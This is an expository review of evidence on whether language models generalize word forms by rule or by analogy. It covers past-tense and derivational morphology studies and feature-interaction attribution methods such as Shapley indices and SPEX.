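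To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs words on which they disagree, and these are hard to find. Albright and Hayes (2002) report in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* that people often give "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling". Analogy with "flung", "clung" and "stung" would produce that answer, but so would a narrow rule that changes the vowel before "ng". Words that resemble nothing in memory are more useful. English speakers who can pronounce the "ch" in the German name "Bach" agree that the past tense of "to out-Bach" ends in a "t" sound, although ordinary English verbs never end in that "ch". Albright and Hayes take this as evidence that people have very broad rules as well as detailed ones.

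### The past-tense debate

Much of the early argument about rules and neural networks concerned the English past tense. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that produced past tenses for both regular and irregular verbs, as an alternative to the idea that speakers know rules. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes the network's main technical weakness. It represented a word as an unordered set of three-sound pieces, and different words can have the same pieces. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but the network could not have told them apart.

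In a 1988 rebuttal, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince estimated that the network ranked the correct past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs, and pointed to errors that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate". In their own dual-mechanism theory, speakers form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory, sometimes extending an irregular pattern to a similar new verb.

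Kirov and Cotterell repeated the test with an encoder-decoder network, in which one part reads the verb and another produces the past tense, both sound by sound. They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and held back a tenth for testing. The network got 98.9% of the unseen regular verbs right but only 28.6% of the unseen irregular ones. However, all its errors on the irregular verbs were the kind people make, such as "throwed".

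The network was also tested on invented verbs. Albright and Hayes had already recorded how often people produced forms like "rifed" and "rofe" as the past tense of "rife". The network's probabilities had a rank correlation with these figures of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for a rule-learning program by Albright and Hayes. On this evidence, the network was the better model of people, though it had no built-in rules.

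That result came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 networks with different random seeds. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were near the top of these ranges.

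Corkery and colleagues treated each of 50 networks as a separate speaker and compared the whole group with the group of people, finding correlations of 0.45 and 0.19. The older rule learner fitted the human data best on six of the eight measures. Stopping training early improved the networks' match with people on invented verbs, but at that stage the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right.

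Another drawback of English as a test is that its regular ending is also by far its most common one. A network that adds "-ed" to new verbs may have learned which pattern is regular or only which is most frequent. German plurals can distinguish these two possibilities. German has five main plural endings, counting "no ending" as one, and none covers a majority of nouns. Only about 4% of nouns take "-s", yet speakers use it for many new words, names and abbreviations. In 1995 Gary Marcus and colleagues argued that "-s" is the German default, the ending speakers use when nothing else fits, and that neural networks would fail to learn this because they extend frequent patterns.

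McCurdy and colleagues asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half rhymed with real words, like "Bral", and half were unusual, like "Plaupf". The speakers varied a great deal, but overall they used "-e" for about 45% of both kinds. They used "-en" more often for the unusual nouns than for the rhyming ones (35% against 25%), and "-s" slightly more often (6% against 4%), so the human pattern was more complicated than a single default. They rated "-en" highest even though they produced "-e" more often, so the method of asking affects results with people too.

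Encoder-decoder networks gave new nouns the ending that people had produced most often. But their answers varied less than people's, and they did not switch to less common endings for unusual nouns as people did. Marcus and colleagues had been wrong about some details of German, but their prediction about networks was correct for this design.

### Using rival models to predict a network

These studies compare networks' behaviour with people's, which gives only indirect evidence about the rule a network uses. A network might differ from people because it works by analogy and they use rules, or because it learned the same kind of rule from different data. An investigator can instead build one simple program that learns rules and another that works by analogy, train both on the same words as the network, and see which better predicts the network's answers to new words.

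Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used this method on GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. They chose it largely because its training text, the Pile, is public. Without the training text, researchers can't give the rule and analogy models the same evidence the network had, or be sure that an invented word is new to the network. Most commercial models' training text isn't public, so outsiders can use only part of the method on them.

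### A program that learns rules

The rule-based program was Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner. It starts with pairs of related words and writes a separate rule for each pair. "Miss" and "missed" give the rule "add a 't' sound after *miss*", and "press" and "pressed" give the same rule for *press*. Since both rules make the same change, the program merges them. It compares the two words backwards from the end, keeps everything they have in common, and replaces the rest with a blank. Both words end in "s", and the vowels before it share several features, so the merged rule adds "t" after any verb that ends in a vowel with those features followed by "s".

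The program then compares this rule with more words. "Laugh" also adds a "t" sound, so another merger produces a broader rule. The program repeats this process and keeps both the narrow and the broad rules, so it ends up with a long list.

It scores each rule by its record on the training words. The scope *n* is the number of words the rule could apply to, and the hits *h* are those for which it gives the right result. Reliability is *h*/*n*. A rule that is right 5 times out of 5 has perfect reliability, but 990 out of 1,000 is more convincing, so the program lowers the score of rules with little evidence:

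$$\text{confidence}=p^{*}-z\sqrt{\frac{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}{n}},\qquad p^{*}=\frac{h+0.5}{n+1}.$$

The number *z* sets how much a small sample lowers a rule's confidence. If *z* is 1, the rule that works in 5 out of 5 cases gets a confidence of 0.79, and the rule that works in 990 out of 1,000 gets 0.99. For a new word, the program uses the applicable rule with the highest confidence.

These rules differ from the single all-or-nothing rule in Pinker and Prince's theory. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) presents its approach as a third option, with many rules of varying strength and no analogy. Such a system can prefer one regular form to another. For example, English verbs ending in sounds like "f" and "s" are always regular, so the program assigns their regular forms especially high confidence. Albright and Hayes found that people are sensitive to this pattern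 too. Graded preferences alone are therefore not evidence against rules.

### A program that works by analogy

The analogical program was the Generalized Context Model, which psychologists first used to explain how people sort things they see into categories. It writes no rules. It stores all the training words and compares a new word with each of them. In a common version, the probability that new word *i* takes ending *c* is

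$$P(c\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in c} n_j\,e^{-d_{ij}/s}}{\sum_{j} n_j\,e^{-d_{ij}/s}}.$$

Here *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance in sound between the new word and stored word *j*, and *s* sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The numerator adds up the similarities to stored words that take the ending *c*, and the denominator adds up the similarities to all stored words. The weight *n*<sub>j</sub> is always 1 in a type-based model, which counts each different word once. In a token-based model, it is the number of times word *j* occurs in the training text. The rule learner also has a type-based and a token-based version, so there are four rival programs.

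A small example shows how they can disagree. Hofmann and colleagues tested how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. One of their invented adjectives, "pepulative", could become "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness". Suppose the training data contain only four relevant nouns, with these invented distances and counts, and that *s* is 1.

| Stored noun | Distance of its adjective from "pepulative" | Similarity | Occurrences |
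|---|---|---|---|
| manipulativeness | 1 | 0.37 | 60 |
| receptivity | 2 | 0.14 | 20 |
| festivity | 2 | 0.14 | 20 |
| emotivity | 2 | 0.14 | 20 |

The rule learner merges the three "-ity" words into a rule that adds "-ity" after "-tive", which is right for three of the four adjectives. There is only one "-ness" word, so the learner has nothing to merge it with and forms no "-ness" rule that covers "pepulative". It therefore adds "-ity" to "pepulative", whichever way it counts.

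The type-based analogy model adds up the similarities, which total 0.41 for the three "-ity" words and 0.37 for "manipulativeness", so it predicts "-ity". The token-based version first multiplies each similarity by the number of times the word occurs. The totals are then about 22 for "-ness" and 8 for "-ity", so it predicts "-ness" with 73% probability.

The four programs split in the same way on the real data. The Pile has 88 "-ity" nouns from adjectives ending in "-lative" and only 27 "-ness" nouns, but "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The two rule learners and the type-based analogy model predicted "-ity", while the token-based analogy model and GPT-J predicted "-ness".

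### What GPT-J does with new adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues needed some adjectives that form nouns regularly and some that don't. Adjectives ending in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability"), and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Those ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two. For example, the Pile has 4,508 nouns in "-ivity" and 2,438 in "-iveness".

They generated 50 nonce adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they compared the string probabilities GPT-J gave to the two nouns, using 12 prompts listed in the 2024 preprint by Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues. Some prompts were explicit requests for a noun, while others contained just the adjective and an arrow. The table shows how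 often each program chose the same noun as GPT-J, averaged over the prompts.

| Adjective ending | Rules, by type (%) | Rules, by token (%) | Analogy, by type (%) | Analogy, by token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All four programs always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", so testing these regular endings could not distinguish them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that earlier claims about rules in language models relied mostly on similarly regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement.

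The "-ive" and "-ous" adjectives helped distinguish the four programs, which all agreed on only 54% of them. The token-based analogy model matched GPT-J best on both endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not form all these nouns by rule and that analogy explains its choices best. This left open the dual-mechanism theory, in which a network might use rules for regular endings such as "-ish" and analogy for the others.

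### Frequency effects in regular words

Hofmann and colleagues tested the dual-mechanism theory on nouns that GPT-J had seen in training. If a speaker forms "selfishness" by rule each time, they don't have to store the word, and how often they have met it shouldn't matter. Under analogy, each stored word has its own weight, so frequency should matter even for regular words.

The first test measured how closely GPT-J follows its training data. Across 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings, it preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time. Even for adjectives in "-ive", where the ending is a poor guide to the noun, the figure was 84.2%. So GPT-J seems to retain information about many individual nouns.

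They then selected adjectives for which the Pile contained only one of the two nouns, and measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between the noun that was in the Pile and the one that wasn't. For every ending and every prompt, confidence was higher when the noun occurred over 100 times than when it occurred at most ten times. The relative increase was larger for variable endings than for regular ones. Variation in an ending's nouns accounted for about 75% of the differences in this increase.

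In an analogy model, this happens because the neighbours of an "-ish" word all take "-ness", so a strong memory of the word itself adds little. The neighbours of an "-ive" word take different suffixes, so that memory matters more. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the ten endings by rule.

### How strong is the case for analogy?

The evidence from new adjectives is weaker than the ranking suggests. For "-ive", the token-based analogy model beat the token-based rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or about one adjective in 50, which was not statistically significant. This analogy model significantly beat both rule models only for "-ous", where it led the closer one by 4.6 points.

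The way of counting words mattered as much as the choice between rules and analogy. The type-based analogy model scored lowest for both variable endings, below both rule models. If investigators had tested only type-based models, they would have concluded that GPT-J uses rules. The results support one combination of analogy and word counts, and don't show that analogy models predict GPT-J better in general.

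Even the winning program disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of these adjectives, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because GPT-J's choice can change with the prompt while the program always gives the same answer. But GPT-J could also be following some third procedure. Both kinds of program compare words by their sounds, whereas GPT-J receives written words, often split into pieces, and can use their meanings. The comparison doesn't include any procedure that depends on how "pepulative" is split into tokens.

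The comparison also used only one rule model and one analogy model, and the debate over the English past tense shows how misleading this can be. Albright and Hayes found that their rule learner matched people better than a version of the Generalized Context Model did, and argued that purely analogical models could not account for past-tense formation. *The English past tense* responds that a different analogical model, developed by Royal Skousen, performs as well as the rule learner, so the failure of one analogical model did not rule out the others. Similarly, a better rule learner might predict GPT-J's behaviour better than the analogy model did.

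The frequency effects count against a theory in which regular words are never stored, but much less against a system that applies rules and also remembers words. Suppose rules of varying strength give the right noun an advantage of 6 units for a regular ending and 1 unit for a variable ending, and memory of the noun itself adds 0.5 units if it is rare and 2 units if it is common. From rare to common nouns, confidence then rises by 23% for the regular ending (from 6.5 to 8) and by 100% for the variable ending (from 1.5 to 3).

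This imaginary system uses rules for every word, yet it shows both patterns that Hofmann and colleagues found. Frequency matters for all endings, but least for regular ones. The second pattern appears because they measured how much confidence rises from rare to frequent words relative to confidence in the rare words. The same boost from memory therefore looks smaller for regular endings, where that confidence is already high.

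Nonce words would give a better test for regular endings, because GPT-J can't have memorised a noun formed from an invented adjective. The investigator could compare GPT-J's confidence in "-ness" for invented "-ish" adjectives that resemble many common words with its confidence for others that resemble none. A rule based only on the ending predicts no difference. There is a small hint that GPT-J also uses the rest of the word. With one of the 12 prompts, it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although the Pile has no nouns ending in "-ishity". In the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier parts of these words influenced GPT-J even though they have no bearing on the choice of ending.

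The "friquish" experiment covered one kind of word formation, mostly in one model, and for "friquish" itself the rule and analogy programs predicted the same answer. Others have still drawn much broader conclusions from the study. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, cites the experiment and then describes the basic computation of a transformer as analogical pattern matching.

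### Comparing the models with people

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the same invented adjectives. The type-based analogy model best predicted the majority choice, matching it for 76% of adjectives in "-ive" and 64% of those in "-ous". GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, the larger and more recent model, for only 44% and 40%.

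They propose that people generalize over different words and largely ignore how often each occurs, while language models are influenced by very common words. This would explain why type-based programs predicted people well and a token-based program predicted GPT-J well. In an interview with Ravindran (2025), Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, suggested that language models may need so much training text partly because they lack a human-like mental dictionary.

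However, the speakers hardly agreed with one another about "-ive" and "-ous". According to the preprint, eleven people judged each word, and their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous", compared with 0.90 for "-ish". When opinion is almost evenly split, a different eleven people could easily produce a different majority. With 50 words per ending, chance alone typically moves a guesser's score by about seven percentage points in either direction, so GPT-4's scores are not clearly worse than guessing.

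The comparison between the two language models has another weakness. OpenAI's service did not provide the probabilities that Hofmann and colleagues needed, so they asked GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred. Hu and Levy showed that such questions can give different results from string probabilities. GPT-4's training data are also not public, so the rule and analogy models had to be trained on the Pile instead. The token-based analogy model again came closest, but it matched GPT-4's choices on only 50% of the "-ive" adjectives, which is chance level. On the "-ous" adjectives it matched 80%, compared with 76% for the token-based rule model.

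In a separate test, Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 rare English words and compared those that can be divided into known parts with those that can't. People rated the divisible words as more familiar, because they recognise the parts of a word like "precancellation" even if they have hardly ever seen the whole word. GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities. Across a larger set of 19,320 words, frequency explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log probabilities and 37% of the variation in people's ratings.

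This fits the idea that GPT-J tracks individual words more than their parts. But GPT-J may still be able to recognise the parts, because the model was trained to estimate how likely a word is to appear in text, and "precancellation" is unlikely to appear. Asking people how often they expect to see each word would have been a closer comparison than asking how familiar it seems.

### Invented nouns in four languages

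Language models should do better in languages with more training text if they generalize from what they have stored, or in languages with simpler grammar if their accuracy depends on the complexity of the rules. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) compared these ideas in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, using 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. They tested 40 native speakers per language and six models: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT.

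In a typical item, a "sottle" appeared in a garden one day and a second one the next, and the person or model had to give the plural. BERT failed almost completely, often answering with ordinary words such as "tree". The other five models did about as well as people overall. Four of them got every Spanish noun right, while people averaged 96%. In English, the models did significantly better than people, who averaged 85%.

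Pantelidou and colleagues had no figures for each model's training text, so they used the number of speakers as a substitute. They took complexity from a database of grammatical features, then fitted two statistical models of accuracy, one using each measure. They compared the two with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. The statistical model using the number of speakers scored 278 and the one using complexity scored 291, so the number of speakers was the better predictor.

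With only four languages, this result depends heavily on a few comparisons:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Complexity score | Rank of the models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 488 | 0.41 | 1 |
| English | 1,500 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Greek | 12 | 0.49 | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 | 0.42 | 4 |

English has the most speakers and the simplest grammar of the four, and Spanish comes second on both counts. The two measures differ only in how they rank Greek and Catalan. The models did better in Greek, as the number of speakers predicts, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). They also did better in Spanish than in English, which neither measure predicts. Pantelidou and colleagues suggest that this was because all the Spanish test nouns had regular plurals, while some of the English ones resembled irregular words.

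A combined statistical model fitted even better, and it implied that among languages with similar numbers of speakers, models do better in the more complex ones. Four languages are too few to establish such a surprising relationship. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) raises a similar problem with other inflection tests. Models do worse on uncommon patterns, but it is unclear whether the patterns themselves are hard or the models have seen too few examples.

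More training text would help both a rule learner and an analogy user, so we can't tell from the study which of the two the models resemble. Its invented nouns weren't chosen to distinguish them either. Pantelidou and colleagues made the nouns by changing the first consonant of real words, as in "rospital" and "watellite", so each had a very close neighbour, and a model could get the plural right by copying "hospitals" or "satellites".

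Both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus". The researchers marked this wrong because they expected "sunguses". The answer makes sense as an analogy with "fungus" and "fungi", but it also fits a narrow rule that turns "-us" into "-i", the kind the Minimal Generalization Learner would produce from words like "fungus" and "cactus".

### Evidence from 2026

Spanish verbs offer a harder test of irregular patterns. "Pongo" ("I put") shares its unusual stem with forms such as "ponga" and "pongas", but not with most other present-tense forms. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb whose stem changed between, for example, "bus-" and "but-", and had to supply a third. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) gave small transformers the same task. The networks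 had learned the pattern from real verbs but didn't extend it to invented ones the way people do. Testing them only on unseen real verbs would not have revealed this difference.

The choice between "a" and "an", which depends on whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, provides better evidence of a general pattern. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes an invented-word test that requires access to a model's internals. For each of three language models, the researchers created 500 artificial tokens by constructing the lists of numbers that represent them. They varied only the component that carries information about the initial sound, and asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence containing the token into English.

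Changing that one component strongly shifted the choice of article in all three models. The models had never seen these tokens, so they could not have memorised their articles. This is close to what a rule predicts, since changing one property of the word changed the output while the rest of the word stayed the same. An analogy model could do the same if its similarity measure gave nearly all the weight to the initial sound, but its predictions would then be very hard to distinguish from those of a rule.

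Similarity of meaning may also matter. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested how people and language models extend grammatical patterns in active and passive sentences. People could generalize from form alone, but the models generalized only when an analogy based on meaning was available, and they consistently did worse on passive sentences. The study tested patterns in whole sentences, so its finding may not apply to plurals or past tenses. Still, it suggests that a fair comparison of rules and analogy should include an analogical program that can compare meanings, which the one fitted to GPT-J could not do.

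## Measuring how the parts of an input interact

Comparing a network with rule and analogy programs requires choosing the programs in advance. An investigator can instead start from a single input and remove or replace its parts, separately and together, to check whether the effect of one part depends on whether another is present. If it does, the network isn't simply adding up the effects of the parts.

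### The pairwise score

Suppose a sentiment network gives these scores, where positive numbers are favourable:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not bad" | 0.4 |
| "not good" | −0.6 |

If the network only added up its words, "not bad" would score −1.0. It actually scores 0.4, which is 1.4 higher. The interaction score measures this difference:

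$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither}).$$

The last term is needed because a network may give a nonzero score when both words are missing. Each of the other three scores includes that starting value, so without the last term the formula would subtract it once too often.

The interaction score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = +1.4 for "not bad" and −0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 0 = −1.2 for "not good". So "not" counteracts the word it modifies. If it only lowered every score by 0.2, both interaction scores would be zero. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) expected negation to appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and wrote that a network needs fixing if no such interaction can be detected.

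The observer needs graded outputs for this, and the choice between logits and probabilities affects the result. Suppose two favourable words each raise the logit for "positive" by 2, while the logit for "negative" stays at 0. The "positive" logit is 0 with neither word, 2 with one and 4 with both, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of −0.28. The words seem to weaken each other only because a probability can't go above 1.

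### Groups of three or more

Larger groups can interact in ways that no pair does. Suppose the same network scores "very" at 0.1, "not very" at −0.1, "very good" at 1.0 and "not very good" at −0.2. The Möbius transform extends the pairwise formula to a group *S* of any size:

$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}f(L).$$

The sum runs over every smaller group *L* that can be made from *S*, including the empty group and *S* itself, with alternating signs. Its results are also known as Harsanyi dividends. For "not very good" they are:

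| Group | Term |
|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "very" | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not", "very" | 0 |
| "very", "good" | 0.1 |
| "not", "good" | −1.2 |
| all three | 0.2 |

The terms add up to −0.2, the score of the full phrase. The three-way term is how much one word changes the interaction between the other two. The interaction between "very" and "good" is 0.1 without "not" and 0.3 with it.

The Möbius term for a pair measures the interaction when all the other words are missing. In a real sentence the other words are usually there, so researchers often average the pairwise score over every possible set of other words. The weights come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the players in random order and credits each with the average change they make on joining. For parts *i* and *j* of an input with *n* parts, the Shapley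 interaction index is

$$I(i,j)=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[f(T\cup ij)-f(T\cup i)-f(T\cup j)+f(T)\bigr],$$

where *T* runs over the sets of other parts. "Not" and "good" have an interaction of −1.2 without "very" and −1.0 with it. The formula weights these equally and gives −1.1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index uses different weights, so that the scores for single words and pairs add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full input and the empty one. It gives −1.13 for the same pair.

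The choice of index makes little difference here, but it can matter more in longer texts. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares four indices on one film review. Three of them, all based on Shapley values, rank "headache" and "instead" as the strongest pair, with scores from 0.25 to 0.33. Each of the three ranks a different pair second: "rented" and "instead", "view" and "instead", or "easy" and "I". The fourth index, which uses gradients, ranks a pair of full stops first.

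All these definitions require the network's output for every subset of the input. An input with *n* parts has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 16,384 for a 14-word sentence, about a million for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. Sampling subsets gives an approximation, but a 100-word text still has 4,950 pairwise and 161,700 three-way interactions to estimate.

### Searching long inputs

Most of these groups probably don't matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used this to find interactions in inputs with about 1,000 parts, while earlier methods could handle about 20. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, while SPEX detects the interaction between them.

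SPEX describes a network's output as a sum of contributions, one for each group of words. A group's contribution is added if an even number of its words are masked (replaced by a placeholder) and subtracted if the number is odd. This is called a Fourier transform. Simple formulas convert it to the Möbius transform and back, but noise in the outputs distorts the Fourier transform less.

SPEX chooses the masks so that the contributions of many groups are added into a small number of totals. Since few groups matter, a total often contains only one large contribution. Further masks make that contribution change sign in a pattern that identifies the words in its group. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line.

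With its standard settings, SPEX needs 39,168 queries for an input of 467 to 973 words. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by using its results to predict a small sentiment network's output for film reviews with randomly masked words. For reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, SPEX explained 73% of the variation using about 86 interactions on average, while the best methods that only add up the effects of single words explained 61%. The gap was much smaller on one set of reading-comprehension questions with 256 to 511 words, where SPEX explained 48% and the single-word methods 44%.

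SPEX needs only black-box access with graded outputs, so Kang and colleagues could also use it on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. When asked whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards this answer, perhaps because these words are associated with the familiar puzzle. Llama 3.2 3B made the same mistake almost as often, but its strongest interactions involved other words, such as "you haven't yet".

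*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries to about a tenth. It relies on the observation that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. In tests on sentiment and image captioning, removing one member from a strongly interacting group left another strongly interacting group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees, which split data on one feature after another, learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, trains a collection of trees to predict the network's outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 contributions are enough to reproduce what the trees have learned.

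Some rules don't have this nested structure. Suppose a network checks whether two brackets match, and the investigator can replace either bracket with one of a second type. Replacing one bracket breaks the match, but replacing both restores it. The pair then contributes strongly to the Fourier transform, while neither bracket contributes on its own. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did poorly on functions with a few strong interactions that weren't nested.

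ProxySPEX also reports the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the network. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use the trees' errors to estimate a correction for this difference. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and can handle inputs with thousands of parts. But the correction becomes noisy for large groups of parts and for long inputs, and they recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

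### Turning tests into if-then rules

An earlier method gives its results as rules instead of numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, looked for a small set of words that is enough to determine a network's answer. For "This movie is not bad", which their network labelled positive, the set was "not" and "bad". If both words stay, the label will almost always be positive even when the rest of the sentence changes. The corresponding rule for "not good" predicts a negative label.

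The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. To test a candidate rule, the program keeps the rule's words in the sentence and randomly replaces others with words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. The rule's precision is the share of these new sentences that get the original label. The program keeps the most precise candidate and adds another word, until the precision is at least 95% with high confidence. Short rules are preferable because they apply to more sentences.

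These rules can reveal grammatical patterns. One system that translated English into Portuguese translated "this" as "esta" when the input contained "this is" and "question", and as "este" when "problem" replaced "question". The Portuguese words for "question" and "problem" have different genders, and the system had learned to make the word for "this" agree with the noun.

But an anchor is a sufficient condition for one answer, not a compositional rule. The rule for "not" and "bad" doesn't cover "not awful". It might also fail for other sentences that contain both words, such as "It was not long, and it was bad", because the program tested it only on variants of the original sentence, in which "not" came directly before "bad". To find a compositional rule, an investigator would have to collect many anchors and work out what they have in common.

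Anchors can also leave out words that matter. *A Sea of Words* (2022) tests the method on classifiers whose rules are known. It proves that an exhaustive version of the search gives meaningful explanations for simple if-then classifiers, but can miss a word that occurs many times in the text. Random replacement rarely removes every copy of such a word, so the search provides little evidence of how the classifier behaves without it.

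### Checking the scores against a known grammar

Interaction scores are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody knows which parts of the input really belong together. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial languages. In one language, a string was correct if its round and square brackets were properly nested, as in "([])()". The networks learned to distinguish correct strings from strings with one wrong bracket, with 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Jumelet and Zuidema reasoned that a network could do this only by following the grammar, so each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner.

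They measured this with the average relative rank. For each bracket *i*, they ranked its interactions with the other brackets, from 0 for the weakest to *N* − 1 for the strongest in a string of *N* brackets. If *R*<sub>i</sub>(*j*) is the rank of its partner *j*, and *P* is the set of matching pairs, then

$$\mathrm{ARR}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\frac{R_i(j)}{N-1}.$$

A perfect method scores 1, and random numbers score about 0.5.

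The table compares five methods using three kinds of replacement. The first replaces the list of numbers that represents a symbol in the network with zeros. The second swaps round brackets for square ones and vice versa. The third samples replacements from correct strings that fit the brackets still present.

| Method | Zeros | Swapped type | Fitting samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation (remove only the pair) | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
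| Archipelago (keep only the pair) | 0.466 | 0.528 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – |

Three methods recovered the matching pairs perfectly or almost perfectly with swapped brackets. But on the same networks, the four methods that work by removal scored between 0.47 and 0.68 with zeros.

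Integrated Hessians requires access to the network's internals to compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes methods that look for interactions in the weights. The other four methods in the table need only outputs, but an observer who can enter only text can't use zeros as replacements.

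Swapping works so well because of the grammar. If you change the type of both brackets in a matching pair, the string is still correct, but if you change any other two, it isn't. A network that has learned the language will treat these cases differently. Training doesn't determine how it should respond to a list of zeros, so scores that use one reflect arbitrary behaviour. The perfect results are therefore good evidence for the method, but they add little to what we already knew about the networks from their accuracy.

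In a simpler language, a string was correct if its first two symbols were the same. The best replacement for this language depended on the method. Group ablation scored 1.00 with replacements from correct strings and 0.53 with replacements from incorrect strings, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with those from correct strings and 1.00 with those from incorrect strings.

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, as "red" depends on "car" in "the red car". To compute the Shapley indices exactly, they used sentences of at most 14 words.

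| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – |

Most of these scores are well above chance, but none is close to 1. Zeros had been a poor choice for brackets, yet here they gave two of the three highest scores. A method chosen for its performance on artificial languages could therefore be a poor choice for English. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either the artificial tests don't predict performance on real language, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical parents than they expected.

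The scores for English may also partly reflect distance, since a word's parent is often right next to it. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, found that distance was the main influence on interactions in BERT and GPT-2, with nearby words interacting most. Among pairs equally far apart, words more closely connected in the grammar still tended to interact more, especially in BERT. A high average relative rank on English sentences can therefore overstate how much the interactions reflect grammar.

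### What to put in place of a removed word

Every interaction score compares the actual words with something else, and a different comparison can change the number a great deal. Suppose the investigator of "not bad" replaces "not" with "very" and "bad" with "good". If "very bad" scores −0.9, the interaction is

$$f(\text{not bad})-f(\text{not good})-f(\text{very bad})+f(\text{very good})=0.4+0.6+0.9+1.0=2.9.$$

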